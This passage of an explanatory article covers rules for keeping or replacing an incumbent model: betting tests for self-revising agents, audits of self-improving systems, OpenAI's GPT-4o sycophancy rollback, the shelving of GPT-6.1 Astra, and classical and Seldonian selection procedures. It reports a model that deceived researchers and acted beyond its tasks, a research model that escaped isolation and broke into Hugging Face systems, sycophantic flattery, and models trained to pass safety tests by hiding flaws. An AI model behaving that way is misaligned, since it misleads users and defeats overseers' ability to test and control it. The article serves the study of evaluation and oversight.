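Suppose the first four items are a win, a win, a tie and a loss. The money rises from 1 to 1.5 and then to 2.25, stays there after the tie, and drops to 1.125 after the loss. Seven wins in a row then raise it to 19.2, just short of the target. An eighth brings it to 28.8, and the loop promotes the candidate after ten wins and one loss.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins at most half of the decided items, so the gambler's money doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the gambler checks. This limit applies to each candidate separately, so testing 100 useless candidates could still produce up to five false promotions on average. Hu and Tang point out that even the limit for one candidate no longer holds if the loop first picks the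 best of four on the same items or reuses the items from round to round.

The test misses real improvements. To be promoted, a candidate must be ahead by at least eight items, which is half of a 16-item selection set. More data doesn't fully solve this. When the test bets half its money on each decided item, the money grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of those items. Consider a candidate that differs from the incumbent on 30% of items and wins 60% of those, a true gain of six points. The test would reject it more than half the time, even with unlimited items. Betting a fifth of the money instead would let the test eventually find this candidate, but only after about 150 decided items, or 500 items in all.

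### Results with no real gain to find

ZayxShawn tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 40 items for selection and a separate pool of 120 to check each promotion. In one experiment, the models answered GSM8K problems with some randomness, as deployed models often do, and no large improvement was available. The table gives averages over three runs per model. A promotion counts as false if it did not raise accuracy on the separate pool.

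| Model | Promotions, keep-if-better | False | Change in accuracy | Promotions, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Keep-if-better made 13 to 21 promotions per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, while PACE made fewer than one per run. Many of the false promotions must have been harmless, since the 3B model performed the same at the end as at the start. The 1.5B model's performance also fell by less than the variation between runs.

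In another experiment, ZayxShawn gave the agent a harmful instruction that a revision could remove, so each run contained one large real improvement. PACE promoted that revision in every run and nothing else. Keep-if-better promoted it too, along with about two other changes per run. Both methods reached the same final accuracy with the 1.5B model. With the 3B model, accuracy was 20 points higher under PACE, but the results varied too much across five runs to be sure of the difference. With a milder harmful instruction, whose removal was worth only 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and keep-if-better gained all 18.

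An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did about as well as PACE in both main experiments. The results are therefore stronger evidence for testing revisions before adopting them than for using betting to test them.

### Why stricter rules did not win whole runs

Hu and Tang reached a less favourable conclusion about strict rules. They compared keep-if-better with three alternatives. The first was a paired test at the 5% level. The second, select-then-confirm, picked a winner on half of the selection set and promoted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. The third, a calibrated gate, used the formula for shared error, with μ and s taken from pilot runs, and also required a positive measured gain. The table gives the real gains with 16 selection items.

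| Model and task | Keep-if-better | Paired test | Select-then-confirm | Calibrated gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | +6.3 | +15.8 | +12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | +14.0 | +1.8 | +7.6 | +11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0 | −2.3 | +0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | 0 | +1.1 | −4.3 |

None of the alternatives beat keep-if-better overall. The paired test missed most of the gain on TREC because it almost never promoted a revision. With 16 items, it needs at least five wins and no losses, and the eight runs of the 7B model produced only one promotion in total. On Banking77, where few revisions help, promoting so rarely did no harm. On average, the calibrated gate finished 2.1 points behind keep-if-better, and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind. Both gaps could be due to chance, but a sizable advantage for the gate is unlikely given the data.

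PACE was not one of these rules. Hu and Tang ran a related betting test with a variable bet in smaller exploratory experiments, with three runs each. On TREC with 16 items, the betting test promoted nothing and gained nothing, while keep-if-better gained 15.8 points. With 64 items the gains were close, at 16.0 points for the betting test and 17.8 for keep-if-better. Hu and Tang tested the published version of PACE only on single decisions with fresh items. With 16 items, keep-if-better lost an average of 0.47 points per decision and PACE gained 0.02. With 128 items, keep-if-better gained 0.50 and PACE gained 0.43.

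The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they tested different situations. The most important difference is probably how much real improvement was available. On TREC, the starting instruction was poor and the first revision usually helped, so a strict test delayed a large gain. In ZayxShawn's experiment with random answers, there was almost no real improvement for a strict test to block.

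Hu and Tang's loops and ZayxShawn's agents also reused the selection set differently. Hu and Tang's loops stored one answer for each item and instruction, so a lucky incumbent kept its score, and they made about two promotions per run with 16 items. ZayxShawn's agents almost certainly answered again each time, since a stored score would have had to rise by more than 50 points to allow 21 promotions on 40 items. Fresh randomness in every comparison removes the protection that lock-in gives against chance promotions, so a strict test matters more.

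Model size and the number of runs matter too. ZayxShawn's clearest loss was in the 0.5B model, which Hu and Tang did not test. Three runs are too few for firm conclusions. In Hu and Tang's exploratory work, keep-if-better with 16 items lost 5.4 points on Banking77 over three runs, but 0.6 in the eight runs of the larger study. Finally, a count of false promotions gives harmless and damaging changes equal weight, so a rule can look much worse by that count than by final accuracy.

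A newer study, *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), does report better final results with a strict gate. It tested agents that edit a "skill document" describing how to do a task. The gate promotes an edit only if its wins reliably outnumber its losses and it breaks few items that the incumbent already solves. This gate had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On one maths benchmark, the score rose from 34.15% to 48.78%, which would match 14 and 20 correct answers out of 41, so the individual differences may come from only a few items. Luck is a less likely explanation for a lead in every combination. Wang and colleagues also tuned the gate's strictness on held-out data, which could explain why it avoided the losses of a fixed 5% test.

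### Checking the gain on unused items

A team can measure the final gain with few extra evaluations, whatever rule the loop follows. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the incumbent on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, about a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items uses on its candidates. The table compares this method with other ways to estimate the gain after 19 rounds, across 151 such runs. The typical error is the root-mean-square error.

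| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection scores | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| Selection scores after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 points | 10.7 points |
| 16 unused items | 32 | 0 | 10.7 points |
| 64 unused items | 128 | 0 | 5.7 points |
| 128 unused items | 256 | −0.1 points | 4.4 points |

Shrinkage removed most of the average bias, but it corrected too much on TREC, where the early gains were real, and too little on the other tasks. The 64-item check was right on average in every setting, but its typical error of 5.7 points was almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2. A check of that size can show that an apparent 15-point gain is false, but confirming a gain of two or three points would take several hundred items.

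Teams that compare many tuned models need an estimate that covers both tuning and choosing. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN, which fixes a shortlist of instructions after the search ends and takes a new set of items. It splits these items in half ten times, each time weighting the instructions on one half and scoring them on the other, then averages the results. In tests with 11 models on maths and law questions, simply reporting the winner's score overstated the reference value by 1 to 3 points on average.

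Some of that difference may reflect real quality. The reference value uses SIREN's weighting, which gives an instruction with five points higher accuracy only about 5% more weight. The reference value is therefore close to the shortlist's average accuracy, and a winner that is truly better than average will exceed it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes estimation error with differences between the reporting rules.

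In other recent experiments, results on held-out data varied widely. In *SPLICE* (2026), a prompt search gained 5.9 points on the data it used for selection and 0.1 on test data. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a run that accepted one of 20 edits and raised its selection score by 15.6 points, while its held-out score fell by 3.2. But in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts improved by an average of 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 on test data, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. A search with a small selection set can also make real progress. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports an improvement from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 held-out tasks after a search that used only 24 tasks.

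### Audits of other self-improving systems

An agent can appear to change when it has not. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, studied models that train on their own answers, which changes their weights rather than their instructions. As a control, they ran the same tests on a copy of Qwen3-8B that had not had this training. When it answered 200 maths problems twice, it seemed to have learned six and forgotten nine between runs, although it was set to give its most likely answer each time. The main cause was that the software processed many requests together, which slightly altered the calculations. Sending the requests one at a time cut the share of problems with a changed result from 8% to 2%.

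A looser definition of progress produced even more false gains. Some studies credit a model with a new ability if it solves a problem at least once in many attempts after never solving it before. By that measure, with 128 attempts per problem, the untrained model appeared to learn 7 of 25 competition problems. Xu and colleagues recommend running an unchanged model through the full procedure several times to measure how large a gain can arise by chance. An instruction-editing loop could do the same by entering an exact copy of the incumbent as a candidate and rescoring it.

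Some agents have no real option to keep the incumbent. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines two methods that save lessons from completed tasks to a memory. Neither checks whether a new lesson improves performance before storing it. One method raised the success rate on web-browsing tasks by 1.5 points, which could be chance. The benchmark's usual order runs roughly from easy tasks to hard ones, and when Ye and colleagues shuffled it, the same method lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results also varied more between repeated runs than they did for agents with no memory. Some stored lessons recommended actions the agent could not take, such as calling an API when it had only a browser.

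Other systems revise an agent's whole harness, meaning its instructions, tools, memory and control code. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, into 45 for developing the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. The average gain on the final test across three models was zero. Selection based on only 10 tasks was very noisy, and each final-test task counts for about three percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

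The same study found large gains when the agent revised its harness for one game while playing it. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which require players to work out unfamiliar rules, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 with one it could revise. The agent was meant to fit its harness closely to a single game, so the changes didn't need to help elsewhere. The games also gave detailed feedback throughout, whereas a small test set gives only a count of right answers.

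## Two OpenAI release decisions: GPT-4o in 2025 and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026

A self-revising agent uses a fixed formula to decide whether to keep a new instruction, but when a company updates a chatbot, people have to weigh test scores against users' reactions and experts' impressions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has publicly discussed two such decisions. In April 2025 it released an update to its GPT-4o model that had done well in tests, then withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it called off the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Both times it had the option of keeping the working model already in use.

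### How the GPT-4o update passed review

The GPT-4o update was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when developers tested them separately, involving the use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. During this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably increased sycophancy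 further.

The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review:

- Automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality, generally looked good.
- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the experts who try out each model before launch said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy.
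- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress.

No test in the review measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the experts' remarks, but launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to reduce the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

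### Weighing good scores against a vague warning

No rule required OpenAI to ship the update. The pressure to ship came from how the company weighed two sets of favourable numbers against a few people's impressions.

The good test results were weaker evidence against sycophancy than they looked. A good score is evidence against a flaw only if versions with that flaw tend to score worse. A sycophantic model and a frank one get about the same score on a maths test, so passing it barely changes the odds of sycophancy. The A/B test may even have favoured sycophancy, because OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the same kind of rating had helped to train the update. A larger A/B test would have reduced the random error in these ratings, but not the bias from users' preference for agreement.

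An expert's vague remark can be informative. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious behavioural flaw, and experts feel that something is off in 60% of the flawed updates and 20% of the others. Such a remark then raises the probability of a serious flaw from 10% to 25%. Good results on tests that can't detect the flaw don't lower that probability.

With these numbers, blocking every update that made an expert uneasy would stop 24% of updates, and three quarters of those would be fine. But a company can postpone a launch while it investigates, and a short delay does little harm when the existing version works well. OpenAI could have asked the experts what felt wrong, or written a test for it, before deciding.

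A company can also gather data by launching an update and watching for trouble. OpenAI noticed the problem this way within two days, but by then the update had reached users everywhere. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It also said that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A week-long A/B test has the same weakness, since a user may enjoy flattery at first and find it irritating or harmful later.

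### What OpenAI changed about blocking launches

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so based on indirect measurements or expert judgement, even when A/B test results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its review and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some models before launch and report problems.

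Under these changes, a behavioural problem can block a launch however good the other results are. Under the old process, it had to outweigh them. A guardrail metric can also block a launch in an A/B test, but it has to be a number, whereas OpenAI's commitment also covers problems that it can't yet measure well.

OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o decision don't give the size of the A/B test, the measured gain or the number of experts who had doubts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the apparent benefit was, or whether the warnings were more common than for earlier updates that turned out well.

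### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to follow GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on September 3, 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI had slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. GPT-6 Astra became the first model designated "critical," and OpenAI initially released it to a limited set of organizations.

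On September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company confirmed this the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking for further directions. Jain added that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

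*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarized the *Journal*'s report. The new model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. These problems were closely related to the expected benefit, because a model that works longer without supervision has more opportunities to exceed its instructions.

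OpenAI again had a candidate that promised to be better than the incumbent in important ways but showed signs of bad behaviour. This time the signs came from testing aimed at that behaviour, and OpenAI stopped the release because of them. In 2025, it had used tests for deception mostly to track progress. Using them to stop a release in 2026 fits the commitment OpenAI made after the GPT-4o rollback, though the public statements don't show whether that commitment determined the decision.

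When OpenAI kept the incumbent, users still had GPT-6 Astra, which had been out for less than four weeks. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new model for the hardest projects. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated November 17. If GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6.1, users waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a better model.

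OpenAI does not appear to have published GPT-6.1's test results, the standard the model missed or the size of the shortfall. It is also unclear whether GPT-6.2 came from a separate training run or from further training of GPT-6.1, and whether other candidates failed in between. The shelving shows that OpenAI can decline to release a model after announcing plans for it internally, but not how often its tests reject a sound model or pass a flawed one.

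### The review steps a model must now pass

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes the current process. The company had tightened its requirements after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A detailed summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages: research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and the safeguards around it.

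| Move | Main checks and safeguards |
|---|---|
| From isolated research to use by staff | Tests of whether the model evades restrictions and how easily people can monitor it; replays of past coding sessions; filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| From use by staff to public release | More tests of alignment and safety; automated attacks on the most advanced models; a review of warnings raised during staff use; outside testing of the most capable models; a system card with the results |

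The first move matters because staff then use the model outside its isolated environment, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. An internal safety group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. If the evidence for safety is insufficient, OpenAI can halt training or withhold the release.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company gave to a few employees. While they were using it, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access. It used the failures to write new tests, improve the model's alignment and add monitoring of whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. A "no winner" decision can therefore be temporary, giving developers time to repair the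 model and test it better.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed the shelving, argues for applying a similar burden of proof earlier. Developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

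### What a duty to release would add

A simple calculation shows what would happen if OpenAI, or any other developer, had to release one candidate from every batch, even when none passed. The figures are invented because no developer has published the error rates of its whole review.

Half of the candidates are sound and half have a serious flaw. A sound candidate passes the safety test 90% of the time and a flawed one 20% of the time. Out of 100 candidates, 45 sound ones and 10 flawed ones pass, so a candidate that passes has a 45/55, or 82%, chance of being sound. Five sound ones and 40 flawed ones fail, so a candidate that fails has a 5/45, or 11%, chance of being sound.

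If each of three independent candidates has a 45% chance of failing, all three fail in about 9% of rounds (0.45³). In those rounds, a company that is allowed to release nothing keeps its current model, while one that must release has to pick a model that is probably flawed.

The result is much worse when sound candidates are rare. If only 5% are sound, all three fail 45% of the time, and the one the company must then release is sound in under 1% of those cases. The table assumes the company releases a passing candidate if it has one. If all three fail and it must release something, it picks one at random.

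| Sound candidates | Rule | Sound releases per 1,000 rounds | Flawed releases per 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | May release nothing | 744 | 165 |
| 50% | Must release one | 754 | 246 |
| 5% | May release nothing | 106 | 447 |
| 5% | Must release one | 109 | 891 |

When half of the candidates are sound, the duty to release adds 10 sound releases and 81 flawed ones. When 5% are sound, it adds 3 sound releases and about 445 flawed ones. In that case, even a company that could release nothing would need a better test or better candidates, because only 19% of the candidates that pass are sound.

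The case for a release also depends on the stakes. If half of the candidates are sound, releasing one that failed testing is worthwhile only when a sound model would do more than eight times as much good as a flawed one would do harm, both measured against keeping the incumbent. If 5% are sound, the ratio must exceed 150. An urgent security fix for a badly broken incumbent might meet the eight-to-one requirement, but a routine upgrade would not.

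A real company would probably release the model that came closest to passing, not a random one. This would help if near misses are sound more often than other failed models. But because of the winner's curse, that model would tend to be further from the standard than its score suggests.

### Flaws shared between candidates

The calculation treats the three candidates as independent, but models from one company probably aren't, because successive versions often share training data, reward signals and a base model. If the thumbs-up signal makes one version sycophantic, it will probably make the next one sycophantic too.

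In the extreme case, the three candidates are either all sound or all flawed, with each outcome equally likely, while the test's errors remain independent. All three then fail the test 26% of the time instead of 9%, and when they do, the chance that they are sound is 0.2%. A duty to release would therefore force the release of a failed candidate more often, and do more damage each time.

Shared flaws also change what a pass means. Suppose two candidates fail and the third passes. If the candidates are independent, the other two results are irrelevant and the third is sound with probability 82%. If they have the same flaws, the two failures also count against the third, and the probability drops to 7%. A company that looked only at the passing test would badly overestimate the chance that the candidate is sound.

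The test can also make the same mistake on several related models. If it always gives related models the same result, testing three is no more informative than testing one. All three then fail 45% of the time, and a failed model has an 11% chance of being sound, as with a single candidate. Real batches fall somewhere between these cases, and a company would have to study its past models to find out where.

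This matters for any model that replaces a rejected one. If GPT-6.2 is similar to GPT-6.1, the earlier failure is still evidence about it, and OpenAI would need stronger results to be confident that the problem is gone. The earlier failure is much less relevant if OpenAI found and removed the cause of the deception.

### Filtering with a safety test and training on it

A developer can respond to a failed test by discarding the model or by training it until it passes. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 LessWrong post, uses an analogy to explain why a pass means less after training. One person looks for a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first to succeed speaks French. Another puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person who can say a certain sentence in French. The prize gives passers-by who speak no French a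 reason to get a translation from ChatGPT, so the winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else.

Filtering works like the first search. The candidates did not adapt to the test, so those that pass are more likely to be sound. Training a model on the test rewards it for passing, whether it becomes sound or learns to hide the flaw.

The post also discusses the objection that filtering helps little when sound models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, only about 2% of the models that pass will be aligned.

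Suppose training on the test in the earlier example leaves half of the models flawed but teaches the flawed ones to pass 80% of the time instead of 20%. A model that passes then has a 53% chance of being sound, compared with 50% before the test. All three candidates fail only about once in 300 rounds, compared with once in 11 without the training. The company would almost always have a winner, even though its models were no safer.

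Training can also fix the problem. If it raised the share of sound models to 80%, and flawed ones still passed 80% of the time, a model that passed would have an 82% chance of being sound, the same as in the original example. The company could not easily tell the two cases apart, because 85% of candidates would pass in the first and 88% in the second. It would need a test that had played no part in training.

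*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues against sharply dividing tests into those for training and those for checking. Almost everything a developer trains on has some relation to alignment, so ordinary training already uses many rough measures of it. According to the reply, some measures are more useful in training and others are better held in reserve, and what a developer leaves out of training determines how well it can measure alignment afterwards. In the GPT-4o update, user ratings were used for both training and checking, while the experts' impressions were closer to a reserved check.

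Even a reserved test loses some of its value with repeated use. If developers change the training after each failure and try again until a version passes, the test influences training through their choices, much as a reused selection set does in a hyperparameter sweep. OpenAI used the failures it found during staff use of its long-running model both to create new tests and to change the model. Such tests can show whether those problems are gone, but finding other problems requires testing the model in situations that the developers did not use to fix it.

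## Algorithms that can return no winner

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because the people in charge were free to release nothing. An algorithm can return no winner only if its designer includes that among the possible outputs. Stockfish's sequential test, the PACE betting test for agents and the score floors for best-of-n sampling all allow this result in some form. Statisticians have worked on such rules since the 1950s, mostly for experiments that compare several new treatments with an existing one.

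### Comparing candidates with a standard

In 1952 Edward Paulson proposed a rule for comparing several experimental treatments with a control. The rule keeps the control unless the best treatment beats it by a set margin. The margin is set so that, when every treatment is only as good as the control, the rule keeps the control with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

The margin has to grow with the number of candidates. In the worked example of a single promotion round, the measurement noise was three points, and a 5% test for one candidate required a margin of 4.9 points. If four candidates are all exactly as good as the incumbent, at least one of them exceeds that margin in 19% of rounds. Raising the margin to 6.7 points brings this rate back to 5%.

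Charles Dunnett's 1955 procedure also allows for noise in the incumbent's score. An unlucky score for the incumbent makes every candidate look better, so the comparisons tend to go wrong together. Because every comparison uses the incumbent's score, the most efficient design measures the incumbent √K times as often as each candidate, where K is the number of candidates. With four candidates, the incumbent is measured twice as often, which gives each comparison 10% less variance than an equal split would for the same total amount of data.

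A high bar protects the incumbent, but it could be so high that nothing ever passes. Robert Bechhofer and Bruce Turnbull's procedures of 1978 therefore come with two guarantees:

- If no candidate is better than the standard, the procedure keeps the standard with at least a chosen probability.
- If one candidate beats the standard and all its rivals by at least a stated amount, the procedure selects that candidate with at least a chosen probability.

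The stated amount is the smallest gain worth having. Gains between zero and that amount lie in the indifference zone, where the procedure promises nothing because the user has agreed not to mind the outcome. (Stockfish's two hypotheses mark out a similar zone for a single change.)

The wider the zone, the less data the experiment needs. Suppose the team in the worked example wants a 95% chance of keeping the incumbent when nothing beats it, and a 90% chance of promoting a candidate that is one point better than everything else. The noise then has to fall from three points to 0.28, which takes about 112 times as much data. If the team cares only about gains of two points or more, it needs about 28 times as much. With the one-point zone, a candidate that is half a point better passes about a third of the time.

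Barry Nelson and David Goldsman adapted these comparisons to computer simulations in 2001. A first stage measures how much each system's results vary, and a second stage collects as much additional data as that variation requires.

These procedures don't require an estimate of how good the proposals are on average, as the formula for the best bar, −μ·e²/s², does. But they gain less than forced replacement when the proposals are good. With the original noise, the 6.7-point bar loses only about 0.01 points a round when the average candidate is two points worse than the incumbent, while forced replacement loses 1.7. When the average candidate is half a point better, the bar gains 0.12 points a round and forced replacement gains 0.83.

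### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on another

The classical procedures assume a short list of candidates. A learning program may search through millions. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, dealt with this by letting only one candidate reach the test. Their method is for reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and an episode is one complete run of the task. It works as follows:

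1. The user sets a standard, usually the current policy's performance, and a permitted chance δ, such as 5%, of returning a policy that falls below it.
2. The algorithm puts a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
3. It searches the training set for the policy that it predicts will perform best, among those that it also predicts will pass the test.
4. It uses the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on that policy's performance.
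5. If the bound is at or above the standard, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the current policy stays.

All the recorded episodes come from older policies, so the algorithm has to reweight them. An episode counts double if the new policy would be twice as likely to produce it as the policy that generated it.

The data split prevents the winner's curse from biasing the result, as a validation test does after an A/B screening. Testing only one policy also matters, because testing even two on the same data could double the chance of a mistake.

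The amount of data required depends heavily on the kind of bound. The strictest, Hoeffding's inequality, assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, only that each difference lies between −1 and 1. Looser ones, such as a t-test, assume that averages are roughly normal. If two versions of a model give different results on 10% of test items and the new one measures three points better, a normal approximation needs about 300 items to put the lower bound above zero, while Hoeffding's inequality needs about 6,700.

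Thomas and colleagues tried their method on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With 50 episodes, the strict bound never changed the policy in 100 trials. With 900 episodes it produced improvements, and a version that limited how far the new policy could move from the old one did so with 400. With 5,000 episodes, all the bounds led to an optimal policy. The method wrongly declared a policy safe less than 0.6% of the time, although the setting allowed 5%.

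They also ran the method repeatedly, each time using the best policy that had passed so far to collect new episodes. The standard for passing stayed at the original policy's performance. This keeps small losses from adding up, as they can under Leela Chess Zero's gate. It doesn't guarantee that each new policy is at least as good as the one before.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the approach to any harm a user can measure. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon. The user defines the undesirable behaviour and sets the maximum acceptable probability of it. The algorithm then looks for the best solution that passes a test for that behaviour on separate data.

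In one experiment, the algorithms used invented data to predict job applicants' ability from the quality of their résumés. They were allowed a 5% chance of overrating one group of applicants relative to another by more than 0.1 on a scale from −3 to 3. A strict version returned no solution in most trials until it had data on about 300,000 applicants. A version based on the t-test needed data on about 10,000.

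In 200 trials at each sample size, the strict version never returned an unfair solution, and the t-test version did so less than 5% of the time. Thomas and colleagues also tested ordinary regression with a penalty for unfairness. It always returned a solution, and with small samples that solution was often too unfair.

The t-test version can be practical on real data. It predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams and returned a solution every time. Standard methods overrated men relative to women by about 0.27 grade points, while the Seldonian versions kept the difference within 0.05 but made slightly larger errors overall. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a Seldonian algorithm found better insulin doses with one to five months of data and never made low blood sugar more common. The project's website, Seldonian ML, also lists sepsis treatment as an application.

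A Seldonian algorithm blocks a change unless the data show that harm is unlikely, whereas a company that uses ordinary guardrail metrics typically blocks a launch only if the data show harm. A very small experiment can rarely show either, so the Seldonian algorithm blocks almost every change and the guardrails allow almost every one. The better default depends on how bad the harm would be and how good the current system is.

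An algorithm may return "No Solution Found" because it has too little data or because no solution can meet the user's requirements, such as two incompatible definitions of fairness. More data will help only in the first case. The output is the same in both cases, so a team that keeps getting it should check whether its requirements conflict before collecting more data.

### A leaderboard that repeats the old score

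Splitting the data works for one decision, but pipelines usually reuse the same test set for many. The problem is extreme in competitions like those on Kaggle, because contestants can tailor each submission to their earlier public scores.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. A contestant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored better than chance and combines them by majority vote. On a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers, 1,000 random submissions bring the public error rate down to roughly 39%, but the combined answers are still wrong half the time on any other data.

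The Ladder, a leaderboard algorithm, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the contestant's best error rate so far is 20%. Submissions with error rates of 19.4% and 35% would both leave the display at 20%, so the contestant couldn't tell them apart. A submission with an error rate of 18.2% would change the display to 18%, because the Ladder also rounds scores to the nearest multiple of the margin.

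This works because it limits how much a contestant can learn. With a margin of one point, the displayed score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. In the attack, each new best score makes the next one harder to reach, so only a handful of the random submissions reveal anything. The final score is then no better than the best of 1,000 random guesses, about 47%.

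Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's worst error grows with the number of submissions k and shrinks with the number of test items n roughly as

(log k / n)^(1/3).

If a leaderboard publishes every score precisely, its error can be as large as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies that quantity by 10 but multiplies the Ladder's error bound by only 1.26. The Ladder still needs a lot of test data, since halving its error bound takes eight times as much.

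A practical version of the Ladder automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. This is more lenient than a 5% test, since a submission that is no better would pass about 16% of the time. Blum and Hardt used this version to rerun a Kaggle photo-rating competition. The rankings of the 200 teams barely changed, and the few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant. Contestants had overfitted very little, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm in a contest without much overfitting, but not how much it helps when there is more.

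The Ladder may also explain why large public test sets often remain reliable under heavy use. Researchers who only check whether their latest model is clearly better than the previous best are in effect following the Ladder by hand.

The protection weakens if one contestant has several accounts, because each account gets its own feedback. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company faces much the same problem if ten teams each tune their own model on one test set and share what they learn.

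### When the best two are nearly tied

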